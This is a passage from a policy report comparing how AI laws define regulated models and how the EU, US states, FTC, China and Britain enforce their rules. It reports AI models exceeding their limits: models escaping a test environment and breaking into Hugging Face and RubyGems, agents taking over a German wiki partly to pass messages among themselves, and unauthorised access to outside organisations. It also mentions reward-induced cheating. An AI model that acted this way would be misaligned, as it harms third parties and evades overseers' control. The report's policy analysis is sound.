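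The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, and how many people and businesses use it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

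The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires such changes when they are necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as after algorithmic improvements. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July 2026.

### Llama, GPT-3 and DeepSeek

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

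6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but little more than a third of California's threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the chips' running time by their top speed and by the share of that speed the training actually used. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If Meta used 40% of that, its 31 million hours come to

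(3.1 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two estimates differ by about a sixth, which would matter only for a model close to a threshold.

GPT-3, arguably the model that started the change in governance, was trained with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about three times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, but the threshold for systemic risk is about 32 times higher than GPT-3's training compute.

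DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, is a more awkward case. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. This took about a twentieth as many chip-hours as training V3, so the total remained well below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, listed R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, fifteen months after EU negotiators settled on the threshold.

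### How fast a fixed threshold ages

DeepSeek could do this because developers keep finding better data, designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If an ability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C / 6ᵗ

Matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train therefore takes about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP two years later, which is less than GPT-3 used. After three years, the time that has now passed since the deal on the AI Act, it takes 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the amount at which the Commission would normally consider a model general-purpose.

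Such gains also weaken the argument that training is hard to hide. Running at 40% of top speed, 1,600 H100 chips would take about six months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 chips could complete a run of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, and some improvements help large models more than small ones, so extending the formula very far would be rash. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Even if the compute needed fell only fourfold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 6 × 10²³ two years later, still far below the threshold.

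As the largest training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

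Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on how much compute its competitors used. A model could also fall below the threshold when a rival trained a larger one, even if it could still help somebody make a virus.

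### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on it can add much more ability than one spent on pretraining, as R1 showed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

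Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens of worked answers with this model takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, made up of these answers and other text, which takes another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as well as the training, so the small model's total is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about a sixth of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although much of the small model's capability comes from a model trained with four times the threshold.

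Training-compute thresholds don't count inference, the running of a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU's rules, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach and found no obligation tied to inference. Yet a user can often get more out of a model by running it for longer. If a program for breaking into servers works on 10% of attempts, and the attacker can see whether each one worked, 30 independent attempts will succeed at least once 96% of the time, with no further training. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference with extra inference.

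### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently outsiders had to guess how much these problems mattered at the frontier. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. Some of the models under 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP and without slowing its research.

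Under California's SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the threshold for a frontier model, however capable it is, so the duties that depend on that status do not apply to it. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so the company itself is covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold. It probably has, since a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above it. The law therefore probably covers the company but not most of the models it released this year. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but SB 53 would not require them for any model below the threshold.

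The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many models that California's misses. But Kaplan gave no lower limit, and some of the smaller Claude models may be under 10²⁵ FLOP too. The thresholds are also likely to miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a frontier model of 2026 took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold by the end of 2027, another developer could then match it with 10²⁵ and would not have to notify anyone. The Commission could still designate that model if it found out what the model could do. Officials in California have no such power. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

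Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models and that it missed an incident involving the model-sharing website Hugging Face (described in a later section), according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

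The investor David Sacks objected in October to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that set the threshold at 10²⁵, warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast gives him some support, but a revenue test like California's would spare most start-ups. In Europe, Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure Anthropic wants American lawmakers to abandon. The purpose of raising the threshold is to keep the group of regulated models small as training runs grow, whereas lowering it is meant to keep covering models of a given ability as they come to need less compute to train.

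### Counting users

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules depend on how many users a service has, and the AI Act also counts users, but in a more limited way. Its Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Hacker and colleagues worry that a compute threshold overlooks small systems built deep into critical infrastructure and includes large models that hardly anyone relies on, and a count of users corrects both errors.

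Counting users would be nearly useless for preventing someone from making a virus with a model's help, because that takes only one user. Nobody can count a model's users before its release, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn how many people run it. Even for a biased hiring tool, the count could mislead. If 500 hospitals buy the tool from one hiring firm, the model's developer may have a single registered customer.

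### Rules for companies

A law could also apply to any company that does enough AI development, whatever the size of each model. This suits risks such as AI-accelerated research, which come from everything a company does with its models. It would also remove the incentive to keep each training run just under a compute threshold. California's revenue test moves toward this approach, but by itself it would miss a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue yet.

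Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the total compute a company spends on making AI more capable. The limit would exempt some safety work and the running of models for customers. Because companies could relabel their research as exempt work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They admit that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

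A company-wide compute limit covers a developer that splits its work into many small training runs, but not a small company that needs little compute. If training keeps getting cheaper, there will be more such companies.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers track pretraining loss, the average error in a model's predictions. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so unlike a compute threshold it accounts for efficiency gains. It also summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

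Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own code, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss has recently been falling at a rate of 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model. The rate is based on only a few months of data, but if it holds, developers have little time to agree on limits.

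One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose one company's software splits a 100-word passage into 130 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 104. If another company's software splits the passage into 180 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has the same total loss but an average of 0.58. Companies could fix this by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Someone outside the companies would then have to keep that text secret so that no company could train a model on it.

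Kaplan's objections are harder to meet. Because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, it can rank finished models in the wrong order. These figures, which 机器之心 reports, include scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

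A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it should without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining runs. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low loss. But they could look worse on tests of finished models only by selling a worse product or lying.

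Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can train a model to cheat. He suggests that this might be less safe, citing misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. But the GPT-4.5 case is enough to rule out loss as the only measure, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside tests of finished models.

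### Testing capabilities directly

The most direct way to find models with dangerous abilities is to test for those abilities. The AI Act already takes this approach in principle, because Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities and treats training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only as grounds for presuming that a model has them.

The weak point of regulating models by capability is the tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected them to play, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The rapid rise in FrontierMath results suggests that a test score written into law would become outdated even faster than a compute threshold. Developers also have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score brings new duties, and they cannot test a model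 before it exists.

Compute has the opposite strengths, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) recommends it as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination, and the results should decide which safeguards a model needs. On this view, the threshold should be low, because including a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, while a dangerous model that is left out may go unexamined until it has done damage. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast is that 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. That is too many for two-day trials with human participants, but all of them could be given a set of virology exam questions, with the trials kept for models that do well.

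A low compute threshold will still miss models like the distilled one above, so a regulator also needs the power to regulate a model based on other evidence, which EU law provides but California law does not.

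## Legal duties and their enforcement

Once a model meets a law's threshold, the developer's duties and the regulator's power to enforce them vary widely between countries. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties and gives its regulator, the AI Office, the strongest powers, although the office has been able to use them only since August 2026.

### What the EU asks of every provider

Article 53 of the Act covers any general-purpose model that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

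The Act requires a copyright policy because EU law lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they can lawfully read them, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve it with a file on its website that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The provider must explain how it finds and respects such reservations.

In the Commission's template for the training-data summary, developers list their main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. Large companies list the top 10% of domains. A large company that collected text from two million domains would list 200,000. A newspaper could check whether its site was among them but could not find out which articles the company had used.

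A provider that releases its model under a free and open licence and publishes the parameters does not have to supply the documentation, though it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most capable models. A provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect both the model and the computers it runs on. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that these duties apply from the start of the main pretraining run until the provider retires the model.

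Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for them. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something its developer never intended but causes no measurable damage.

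### What signing the Code changes

A provider that signs the Code of Practice has the same duties as one that doesn't, but an easier way to prove that it has met them. A signatory can point to the measures in the Code, while a non-signatory must show by some other adequate means that it complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

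Companies that sign the Code can still face enforcement. The Act would presume that a company complies if it followed an official European technical standard, but it does not extend that presumption to the Code. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the Code to reassess risks after serious incidents.

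Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's documentation and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August, but DeepSeek and Alibaba still have to comply with Article 53 of the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

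### What the AI Office can do

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. The Office might, for example, suspect that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks and that the provider's tests missed this.

No national regulator shares this authority, so the AI Office would handle the case alone. It would normally start with a technical compliance dialogue, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the European Commission's first tool of choice. The office had been holding these dialogues for a year before it gained any power to punish. If dialogue fails, Article 91 lets the office demand documents and test results. Article 92 then lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including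 its source code.

If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, Article 93 lets the office require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

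The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million maximum is 15% of turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A company can also be fined for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so it cannot safely hide a breach by staying silent.

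Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

The office also needs people to report possible violations. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a tool, opened in November 2025, that lets a provider's employees, contractors and shareholders report violations anonymously. Downstream providers have had their own complaints channel since the end of July 2026. Our hiring firm could use it if the developer refused to say where its training data came from. But the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and give reasons. A small firm that depends on one developer may therefore hesitate to complain, even though the Commission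 promises confidentiality.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, and read the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

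On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, and AI labs were sent separate questions about security. These covered protection against theft and attack, access for outside testers, and monitoring after release.

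The letters soon looked less routine, after several incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers this the first time Brussels had publicly raised that power over specific incidents. In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, because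 some of the models had not been released.

Early compliance with the duty to report incidents has been uneven. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI did report a case in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers had found the agents on the wiki. The Commission would not disclose when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company filed it without undue delay. A duty to report is of limited use if the provider doesn't notice the incident, or if nobody else can tell that a report is missing.

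By early December the Commission had announced no fine under these rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as our hiring tool, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change Articles 53 and 55 or the date on which the AI Office could begin to enforce them.

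The Commission's original 2021 proposal put duties on the hiring firm and none on the developer. Until December 2027 the arrangement is nearly the reverse, because the developer has enforceable duties and the hiring firm's main duties have not begun.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. Our hiring firm rents its model from another company, so a national authority will supervise its tool. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

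The amendment added one prohibition, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It took effect in December 2026.

### Washington

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for developers of foundation models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It did not give the government power to stop a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

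Members of Congress have since proposed several very different laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model unless the developer took part in a government testing programme. After the incidents of July 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

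Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

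### California and New York

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, adopted most of these recommendations but did not require outside evaluation.

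Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of risks from models it uses internally.

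Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically harms nobody can therefore fall outside the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover incidents like the one on the German wiki.

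SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

An early dispute showed a weakness in requiring companies to follow their own rules. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group believed it lacked the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A vague framework lowers a company's risk of violating such a law, and SB 53 sets no minimum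 level of safety.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will still have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

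### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

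A company that promises customers a safeguard and doesn't provide it may have deceived them. When a developer publishes more about safety, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more claims to check against its conduct. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it typically obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

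The FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices covers models of any size, including those below California's threshold. It does little to help a third party whose computers a model attacked, unless the FTC can show that the developer's conduct was unfair to consumers. It would also be harder to accuse a developer of deception if it had made no promises.

### China, Britain and the Nordic proposal

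China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information and keep out content the government forbids, including political content. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard called for testing a model with at least 1,000 questions and for at least 90% of the answers to be judged acceptable. Officials can inspect a service and require an explanation of its training data and algorithms.

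Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but relies on the companies' cooperation. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

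Finland and Norway have started an initiative for an international body to monitor AI. The body's value would depend largely on whether governments let it examine models and company records. Without that access, it would have to rely on what developers chose to disclose.

### The regimes compared

| | Whom it binds | Main duty | Sanction | Regulator's access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Can require it |
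| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No general right |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No general right |
| FTC | Most businesses | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Orders, with penalties for breaking them | Can demand documents and testimony |
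| China's 2023 rules | Providers of public generative AI services | Control training data and content; pass assessments | Warnings, suspension, penalties under other laws | Can inspect services |
| Britain | No one, under a law specific to models | Voluntary cooperation | None | By agreement |

### Whether the rules burden innovation

Companies complained about the EU's rules well before anyone enforced them. Google agreed to sign the Code but warned that the rules could stifle innovation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Lawmakers later granted a delay for high-risk uses only. OpenAI has called for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach".

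These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but there is independent evidence that EU regulation can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Compliance is a greater burden for small companies, which have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

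The comparison with Articles 53 and 55 is imperfect. The privacy law applied to every app that handled personal data, while the costliest duties in the AI Act fall on a small number of developers that spend very large sums on training. A competent developer would record much of the required information anyway. Some of the best-known delays to AI products in Europe had causes other than the AI Act. Apple blamed competition law when it held back its AI features in 2024, and Meta postponed its assistant after Ireland's privacy regulator objected.

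The complaint that the laws duplicate each other is more convincing. From January 2027, a single incident may require reports to the EU, California and New York, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. Writing three versions of a report takes up lawyers' time without improving safety. A common form would remove much of that work without weakening any of the laws.

### Whether the rules are too weak

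The AI Office's staff is small for its task. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, Soares put the unit at 38 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

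METR's investigation of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks and covered one question at one company. If such a team has four people, examining each of the Code's four compulsory risks at ten developers would take the AI Office 1,760 person-weeks (40 investigations × 4 people × 11 weeks). A unit of 38 people who each work 44 weeks a year has 1,672 person-weeks, so the work would occupy the whole unit for more than a year. Developers would have released many new models in that time.

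The office does not have to examine everything. It can call on outside experts, including a 60-member scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Staff numbers also matter less when breaches are easy to see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training-data summary, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had offered only broad descriptions. The Commission could not yet impose fines at that point, so its response to those summaries now will be a better test of its resolve.

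Political pressure may also hold back the AI Office, because most of the providers it would fine first are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the AI Office is unwilling to act. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in its first case under the Digital Services Act, which it opened in December 2023. A case that long can still matter when it ends because a social network changes slowly. If the AI Office had opened a case in its first month and taken as long, the case would end in August 2028, when the provider would probably have replaced the model several times. The powers to demand access to a model and to restrict it are therefore likely to matter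 more than the fines, provided that the office uses them before the model is replaced.

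## Harm from a model before its release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and used four accounts on other companies' online services. Nobody was physically hurt, and no human had told the models to attack anyone.

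The problem of many hands hardly arises here, because OpenAI trained the models, set up the test, reduced the safeguards and ran everything itself. There was no hiring firm or hospital to share the blame. But most of a developer's legal duties begin when it places a model on the market, and this harm came from a test before release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month, according to DW. Customers could not have used the versions of the two models involved in the attack, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their capabilities.

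### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Lawmakers had good reason for this exemption, because most experiments harm nobody and the most demanding safety tests have to happen before release. But it makes sense only if the experiment stays in the laboratory.

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. An attack on a real company may seem to fit, but OpenAI meant to keep its models contained, so its lawyers could argue that this was a laboratory test that went wrong. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory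 black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Avoiding such a gap is a sensible aim, but the Act's text does not clearly achieve it.

The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident separately and that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 of the Act gives this view some support, because it exempts a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A cybersecurity test looks purely internal, but this one did affect people's rights if the data the models took included personal information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty".

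The Commission's view that systemic-risk duties start with pretraining works well for a model the provider later sells. But OpenAI never planned to sell the research model, and a company could keep its most capable model in-house for years.

Constantin reports that the AI Office's requests for information already cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

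### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

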